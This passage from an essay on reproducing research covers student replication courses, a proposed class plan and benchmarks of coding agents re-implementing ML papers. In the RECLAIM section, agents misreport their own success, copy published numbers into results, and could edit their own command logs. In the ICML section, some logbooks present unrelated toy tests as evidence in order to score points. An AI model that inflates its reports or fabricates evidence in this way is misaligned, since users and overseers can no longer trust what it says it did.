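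The organisers have a point about simple reruns of the original code. But a new re-implementation with ten seeds also counts as a "simple" reproduction, and they could ask for that directly in calls for papers instead of asking for novelty.

### Shared supervisors, shared code and beginners

Several reports on the same paper are often not independent tests of it. The challenge's organisers suspect that duplicates arise because courses assign several groups to the same paper to simplify logistics. These groups may attend the same lectures, ask the same supervisor about an unclear equation and start from the same repository. In July 2025, TMLR (2025) certified a report on "Competition of Mechanisms", a paper about how language models handle conflicts between learned facts and false statements in the prompt. Maria Heuss co-wrote both this report and a second certified report on the same paper.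 A shared co-author can easily carry an interpretation from one report to the other.

Four reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would count as only 1.6 independent reports under the formula for correlated training runs. Nobody has measured this correlation for student reports.

Inexperience is a fairly small obstacle, at least when students run existing code. *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023) describes an introductory class on natural language processing in which students reproduced three recent papers. Their technical skill and understanding of the papers had only a small effect on how they fared, while the original authors' documentation and code had a much larger one. The time students needed varied greatly, regardless of their background. An earlier report on the class, *Reproducibility Beyond the Research Community* (2022), adds that the least experienced students needed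 more trial and error and used more computing power.

The researchers had already reproduced every paper themselves, within two hours of setting it up, so if a student failed, the published result was not the cause. Other courses could do the same. However, working code was available for these papers, so the findings don't show how well beginners can write a missing loss function from an ambiguous description.

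### Eleven years of replications at Stanford

Psychology, unlike machine learning, has a complete record of what happened to every project in a course. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) covers a graduate methods class at Stanford from 2011 to 2022. In ten weeks, each student chose a published experiment, rebuilt it, registered the analysis in advance, collected new data (usually from paid participants online) and wrote a report. Boyce and colleagues analysed 176 of the 210 projects, leaving out those that collected no new data, were not experiments or had missing records. They did not select for outcome or publication.

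Two raters scored each replication from 0 (failed) to 1 (succeeded) in steps of 0.25, and the average was 0.49. The raters initially disagreed on 26% of the projects and settled these by discussion. For 136 projects, Boyce and colleagues could check whether the new result lay inside the original's prediction interval. It did in only 61 (45%), compared with the 95% expected if the two studies differed only by chance. The median effect fell from 0.61 standard deviations in the originals to 0.28 in the replications.

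Some kinds of study replicated far more often than others:

| Feature of the original study | Average score with the feature | Average score for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant sees several conditions (alternative: only one) | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Several stimuli per condition (alternative: only one) | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Cognitive psychology (alternative: social psychology) | 0.58 | 0.36 |

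These features tend to occur together, so Boyce and colleagues also fitted a model with all the predictors. The odds of a higher score were about 2.6 times as high when each participant saw several conditions, with a 95% range of 1.0 to 7.3. In the 112 projects with full statistics, the odds were 3.3 times as high when the original effect was one standard deviation larger, with a range of 1.1 to 12.4. The ranges are wide, and the results are only correlations because the researchers controlled none of the features.

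The size of the student's sample relative to the original made no visible difference to whether a study replicated. This is surprising, since having too few participants is an obvious reason for failure, but perhaps students collected small samples mainly when they expected a large effect. Sixteen of the original studies had authors at Stanford, and these replicated about as often as the rest. This is mildly reassuring about Siegen, but sixteen studies are too few to rule out a considerable bias.

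Boyce and colleagues set out to estimate the chance that a graduate student can repeat a finding well enough to build on it. They don't interpret the failed replications as evidence that the original findings were false positives. Some replications had too few participants or careless participants, and in many cases the cause of the failure was unclear.

A success rate of 49% is in fact compatible with very different shares of true claims. If re-implementers find a real effect with probability h and report a false one with probability f, and a share π of the claims is true, the expected success rate is

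πh + (1 − π)f

Setting this equal to 0.49 gives:

| Chance of finding a real effect (h) | Chance of a false success (f) | Share of claims that are true (π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

The same record could therefore come from unreliable students testing a mostly sound literature, or from reliable students testing a literature in which half the claims are wrong. To tell which, instructors have to measure how often their students miss a real effect.

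### From psychology to machine learning

The Stanford percentage should not be applied to explainable AI, because the causes of failure differ. Psychology students had to recruit new people, and 53% of the projects moved an experiment from the laboratory to the internet. Machine-learning students can usually download the original images and often the original code, but they face other obstacles, such as a missing temperature limit or a GPU that is too small. Raff's higher success rate does not predict how students will do either, because he was an experienced researcher with no deadline.

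Most students in the Stanford class are in their first year of graduate school, and each works alone on one finding. Amsterdam students work in groups and have fewer weeks, but they often test several claims.

The two strongest predictors probably carry over, because they have a statistical explanation that doesn't depend on psychology. Large effects are easier to distinguish from noise. Showing several conditions to the same participant removes the differences between people from the comparison, just as running two post-hoc methods on the same trained network removes some of the differences between networks. A large gain for a post-hoc method should therefore reproduce more often than a small gain for a training-time method. Testing this would require collecting every report from a course, including those never submitted to a journal.

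### A four-week plan for a class

The plan below is an untested proposal based on this evidence. Two groups work on each paper without contact until the end of the third week.

| Time | Each group | Course staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | – | List affordable papers, draw some at random, and add one or two results they have already reproduced |
| Week 1 | Writes down one claim, logs the gaps and proposes a success criterion | Merge the two proposals into one criterion and send the authors a single list of questions |
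| Week 2 | Builds the baseline and tests the metric, then adds the method | Compare the baseline with known results |
| Week 3 | Trains both with at least five seeds on one setting, runs one metric check and uploads everything | Freeze the uploads |
| Week 4 | Reads the other group's code, looks for the cause of any disagreement and writes the report | Combine the results |

If a course draws papers at random from a defined set, such as all explainable-AI papers from one conference whose main comparison takes less than four GPU-hours per run, its results can be generalised to that set. Results that staff have already reproduced serve as a control, and students should not know which ones they are. If eight of ten groups find a gain that is known to be real, the estimated chance that a group finds such a gain is 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.97. Because this interval is so wide, a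 course would need to pool several years of results to get a useful figure.

One claim per group is enough, because a paper usually makes several and a group that tests all of them in four weeks will probably test each one badly. The written criterion prevents disagreements like the one over the label-free CIFAR-10 result. At Stanford, the raters disagreed on a quarter of the projects even though students had registered their analyses in advance.

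The two groups should have different supervisors and should not share code. Authors will often supply a missing setting, and both groups need that answer, but each should first log how it would have filled the gap on its own. The log should also name the tools each group used, because groups that use the same coding agent may end up with the same guesses.

If each run takes four GPU-hours, five seeds each for the baseline and the method take 40 hours on one GPU, less than two days. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds, five seeds each give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.8 points. When the published gain is much smaller, staff should choose another paper or a setting that needs less compute, so that students can run more seeds.

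The metric check can be small, such as scoring a random pixel order on every network. With more time, the group could train one extra network for the red-dot control.

The final report should give one of four verdicts. In this example, the paper claims a gain of 2.0 points and the criterion is an average gain of at least 1.0.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
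| Reproduced | The whole interval is above the criterion | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| False | The whole interval is below the criterion, the baseline matches and no open gap could change the result | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Not shown | The interval includes the criterion | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Not reproducible as published | The group can't build the method, or the answer depends on how it fills a gap | Any, or none |

"False" here means only that the claim, as written down by the group, fails in the setting the group tested. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 would still be evidence of a real but smaller gain, and the group should say so in its report.

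### Pooling the groups' results

The staff should first compare the two groups that worked on the same paper. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.25 for each group's gain and 0.36 for the difference between the two gains.

If the groups find gains of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is well within the noise. Averaging them gives 0.7, with an interval of about 0.3 to 1.1. If they find 1.2 and −0.2, the difference is almost four standard errors, and the average of 0.5 describes neither program. The groups should then spend the fourth week looking for the cause, starting with the settings on which their logs differ. They can correct mistakes, but the report must still give the frozen results. Otherwise the groups might look for mistakes only in the program whose result they disliked.

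Two groups that agree may share a mistake, so ten seeds from two groups are not quite the same as ten independent tests. The interval above also omits variation between implementations that is too small for two groups to notice. Among the 112 Stanford projects with standardised effects, allowing for the usual variation between laboratories raised the share of compatible results to 63%.

The rate at which two groups disagree gives an estimate of how reliable their reports are. If each group independently misses a real gain with probability m, one group finds it and the other misses it with probability 2m(1 − m), which is 48% if m is 0.4 and 18% if m is 0.1. Planned duplicates make this estimate possible, although the challenge's organisers regard duplicate reports as wasted effort and tried pre-registration in 2019 and 2020 partly to reduce them. The disagreement rate doesn't capture errors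 that both groups make, so the course also needs the control papers.

The staff should count results across a course by paper, since two reports on one paper are not two tests of the literature. They should count the control papers separately. If 9 of 20 randomly drawn papers reproduce, the rate is 45%, with an interval of 23% to 68%. After eight such years, the interval would shrink to about 8 points either side. The staff should publish every verdict, including those of groups that ran out of time, and list "not shown" separately from the failures.

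### Grading

Students will stop looking for bugs as soon as they get the result that earns a better grade, whether that means reproducing the published gain or showing that a famous paper's gain disappears. The grade should therefore not depend on whether the gain reproduces, or on how closely the numbers match the published ones or the other group's. It should also give no credit for the number of datasets or for new ideas, because both take runs away from the main comparison.

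Staff can award perhaps half the marks before students have any results, based on the claim, the criterion, the log of gaps, and the tests of the baseline and metric. The rest can depend on whether another student could repeat the runs from the uploaded files and whether the conclusion follows from the interval. A group that carefully runs five seeds and concludes "not shown" should be able to get full marks.

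Submission to TMLR should be voluntary and start after grading. By then the original comparison will be on record, and groups that want to can add an extension with new seeds.

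## Re-implementation by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can operate a computer by writing commands. A surrounding program runs each command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next one. An agent can download a repository, install packages, write missing functions, start training runs and fix errors. These tasks make up most of the programming in a student reproduction.

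### How RECLAIM tests agents

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the central claim, and fixed its published value and a tolerance. For SharpZO, a method for adapting image-and-text models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on one dataset. They set a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. They could take the computing time directly from only 20 of the papers and estimated it for the other 80.

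The agent received the paper, links to whatever its authors had released, and the target value. It had to work out from the paper which settings produced that value. It could use up to 300 rounds of commands and then had to write a report.

A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each run from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. The grader was told to treat the agent's report as unverified and trace every number to the command that produced it. It could recompute a metric from saved outputs but never repeated the experiment. A serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper, set the score to 0, which happened in 53 runs.

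The table shows the share of papers each agent reproduced, by what the authors had released:

| Agent | Code, data and weights (34 papers) | No weights (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

Each column has so few papers that the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 25% to 59% for the best rate with everything released, and about 5% to 32% for the best rate without code. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from 41% to 12% is larger than chance would plausibly produce. But each column contains different papers, and authors who release no code may also write less complete papers. Hiding the code of the 34 fully released papers from the agents would show how much the code itself helps.

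### Why the agents failed

The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful runs that rebuilt a method, the agents typically checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before using much GPU time, as a careful student does with the baseline. In 38 runs, the agent measured the wrong released model or file. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

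Failed runs used 29% of their GPU budget on average, so most agents stopped with GPU time left for more experiments. One of the 48 runs on the 12 papers with 96-hour budgets succeeded, and the agents used 6.2% of the available time on these papers. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that experiments that need more GPU time are also more complicated.

In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Some of these programs may be correct. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between seeds, one run of a correct program will differ from a single published run by more than half a point about 38% of the time. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with and ran each agent once per paper, so they can't tell correct programs from mistaken ones in these cases.

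A successful re-implementation can also show less than it seems to. The grading rules accept a single training run within the tolerance. An agent could get a matching 79.42% for SharpZO without running any baseline, so the match alone doesn't show that SharpZO improves on anything.

The agents' own reports were unreliable. They described 128 runs as reproductions, but the grading model accepted only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and got credit for 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and got credit for 27.

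Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, without seeing the model's scores. They agreed with the model on which runs were reproductions with an F1 of 0.82. If they accepted 73 runs, as the model did, then 60 runs were accepted by both, and each accepted 13 that the other rejected. Automated grading with this level of agreement can be used to estimate the overall reproduction rate, but a single verdict shouldn't decide whether a student passes. Only one person graded each run, so it is unknown how often two people would have disagreed.

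### Results for other agents

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. They mention that recent models have effectively solved CORE-Bench, an earlier test in which agents rerun released code. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, which makes it much easier than RECLAIM.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could reproduce 48 social-science papers using only the original data and the information in each paper. The sign of the result agreed in over 85% of cases, and over 70% of results fell within the 95% interval. These rates are probably too optimistic for experiments that train neural networks, because social scientists typically fit a statistical model to a fixed dataset, which takes little computing and gives the same answer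 every time.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to replicate papers. Faraday has 27 billion weights, uses other coding agents as tools, and outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back from its training. It was trained on scores from an automated judge, which graded each attempt against a list of criteria. If the same judge scored the final test, Faraday had an advantage, because it was the only model trained on that judge's scores.

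The same agent can test different things when it repeats a run on the same paper. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs on four papers in which the agent broke each paper into targets and had to record evidence for each one. The runs eventually matched all 158 targets, but repeated runs divided the same paper differently and varied in how closely they reproduced its numbers. An agent that chooses its own targets can complete all of them and still miss the claim a reader cares about.

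### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions event

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised a much larger experiment from 15 July to 2 August 2026. According to its *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants chose papers from the ICML 2026 conference, had their own coding agents try to reproduce them and published logbooks of the results. The main prizes were $4,000 in GPU credits, and Hugging Face offered the first 750 applicants $20 each for computing.

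Abid (2026), in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The categories below overlap:

| Outcome | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced (266 papers) | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams (242 papers) | 11% |

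These totals are close to those of another participant, who used the event's public data and found 6,836 logbooks linked to a paper and 240 papers with conflicting verdicts. The participant posted this count in a reply to ProCreations, the account in second place. The 11% understates how often teams disagreed, because only papers tried by at least two teams can have conflicting verdicts.

A language model, GLM-5.2, judged the logbooks claim by claim:

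| Verdict | What the logbook contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Evidence for the claim | 2 |
| Falsified | Evidence against the claim | 2 |
| Toy | A test at reduced scale or scope | 1 |
| Inconclusive | No answer either way | 0 |

Giving "verified" and "falsified" the same number of points was sensible, since participants gained nothing by favoring one over the other. But an honest "inconclusive" earned no points, and every extra claim added to a participant's total. The leading account published 363 logbooks in 19 days, about 19 a day, which leaves little time for a person to check any of them.

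Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed toy experiments only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and required the logbook to state why. Replacing a paid model with a similar open one did not make a test "toy", as long as the model wasn't the paper's own contribution. Some substitute experiments had almost no connection to the claim. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a model ten problems, found that extra attempts solved none that the first had missed, and presented this as a stand-in for claims about improved reasoning. Its author expected one point for each of two toy results.

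### When two agents disagree

The participant who checked the leaderboard found 405 identically worded claims that the judge had marked as verified for one team and falsified for another. One was a mathematical statement about a range of α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 model widths and found that the statement failed there. Another agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence.

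The judge graded each logbook by the evidence in it, so both verdicts were defensible. But the endpoint test was the better experiment, because a single counterexample within the stated range refutes a general mathematical statement. A count of the verdicts would not have shown this difference in quality. A "verified" label from this event means that one logbook contains supporting evidence, which is much weaker than showing that the claim is true.

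### "Falsified" without an experiment

ProCreations' *Falsification logbook* on REL, a test of reasoning in language models, lists all six of the paper's claims as falsified. The agent never ran a language model. It recalculated the claims from the paper's own tables and figures, which took a few seconds. Three of the six show how much the word can cover:

| Claim, as the logbook gives it | Recalculated from the paper's data |
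|---|---|
| Accuracy on one task falls by 93% | It falls by 90.97% |
| Accuracy falls by 39.7% between two tasks | It falls by 39.7 percentage points, or 60.43% |
| Three average scores apply to one subset of the tests | They are averages over all the tests, and in the subset the ranking reverses |

The 93% is a small numerical error that hardly affects the argument. The 39.7% may not be an error, since the logbook's folder name for this claim describes it as a "39.7-point decrease". The third problem is serious because it changes which task looks hardest. All three received the same verdict, and none of them shows whether another team would get the same scores by rerunning the test.

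Simple arithmetic on a paper's released data can refute an important claim. ProCreations' *Reproduction logbook* on a paper about training language models to reason examines the claim that certain rewards both reduce shortcuts and improve reasoning. In the paper's released table, the shortcut rate falls from 0.460 to 0.380 or 0.250, depending on the reward. But the share of hard problems solved in 128 attempts also falls, from 0.428 to 0.031 or 0.007. The paper's own data therefore contradict the claim that reasoning improves, and a new training run could not change that unless the table is wrong.

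Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Abid reports that some of these claims were wrong, while others exposed real errors, including a flawed theorem and a loss function that differed between paper and code. Several authors confirmed the problems and started correcting them.

### Explainability papers

Neither source gives a success rate for explainable AI. Salunkhe and colleagues group their results by agent, released material and computing budget, not by subject. The event's page lists a program called ConEx Saliency Maps, which produces concept-based saliency maps, but gives no verdict for it.

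A post-hoc experiment on a downloaded network is most like the RECLAIM papers that released everything. LICO, whose repository lacked a complete training loop, is closer to the papers without code. An agent can match a published insertion score and still produce the wrong saliency maps, because many maps can give similar scores. Abid argues that people are still needed to assess qualitative results, and the appearance of a saliency map is one such result.

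### More runs from the same four weeks

RECLAIM runs cost $12.21 on average, of which 78% was for GPU time and less than $3 was for the agent's own work. Agents make code much cheaper but don't change the price of a training run, so a class benefits mainly by starting its runs earlier. If an agent saves a group one week of programming, the group can use one GPU for 168 more hours. At four hours per run, that is enough for 21 extra seeds each for the baseline and the method.

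When a passage in a paper is ambiguous, a group can also implement each reading and compare the results. LICO leaves at least three choices open: the sign of the distance in the matching loss, whether each class has its own context tokens, and whether to shuffle the tokens. An agent could write the eight resulting versions in an afternoon. At the speed one Amsterdam team measured for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, training all eight once for 100 epochs would take about 50 hours, and training each with five seeds would take almost 250. A group could train all eight once, then retrain the two most promising with new seeds. It should leave the first scores out of the final average, because the highest scores among eight single runs are probably due partly to luck.

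### Agents that share mistakes

If two groups in the class plan use the same agent, their agreement is weaker evidence, as it is when they share code. In RECLAIM, some types of failure were concentrated in particular models. Qwen3.6-27B accounted for 19 of the 31 runs that failed before producing any number, and MiniMax-M2.7 for 11 of the 24 runs that failed while installing software. Nobody has measured how often two runs of one agent misread the same equation in the same way, but it would be unwise to assume that their errors are independent.

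Assigning different models to the two groups helps, though both models may have been trained on the same public repository. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that their agents may have been trained on the papers' released code. An agent that has memorized this code can repeat its bugs while appearing to work from the paper. Students can ask the agent to cite a passage from the paper for every setting it chooses, and can then log any setting without one as a gap. They should write down their own interpretation before seeing the agent's.

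### Checking where a number came from

Students used to spend most of their time getting a program to run. With an agent, they can have a finished table on the first day, and the harder job is checking whether its numbers came from the experiment described. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes the same shift in eight research-software projects. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a program that finds where short sequences read from cells belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 short sequences from yeast, and they agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. A re-implementer usually has no trusted old version to compare with, so they need other checks.

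Each result should have a record of the exact code version, command, seed and data, saved where the agent can't change it. RECLAIM did this only partly, because its agents could edit the log of their own commands and no automatic check would have detected it. A short script should then calculate every entry in the results table from the saved outputs, so that nobody, including the agent, types in a number by hand. Finally, a student should repeat one run from an empty folder, once with the same seed and once with a new one. The same seed should give nearly the same result. If the new seed gives the same score to several decimal places, the program may not be using the seed, or it may be reading a stored number.

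Students should also write the known-answer tests themselves, such as the five-block image with a deletion score of 0.265. If an agent writes both the program and its test, it can make the same error in both.

Agents can also check papers against their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent called AuditOwl to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, mostly missing code and differences between text and program. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. A group that runs such an audit in the first week might find a mismatch like the reversed sign in LICO. But the number of problems AuditOwl missed is unknown, so a group that gets a clean audit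 still has to read the loss function line by line.
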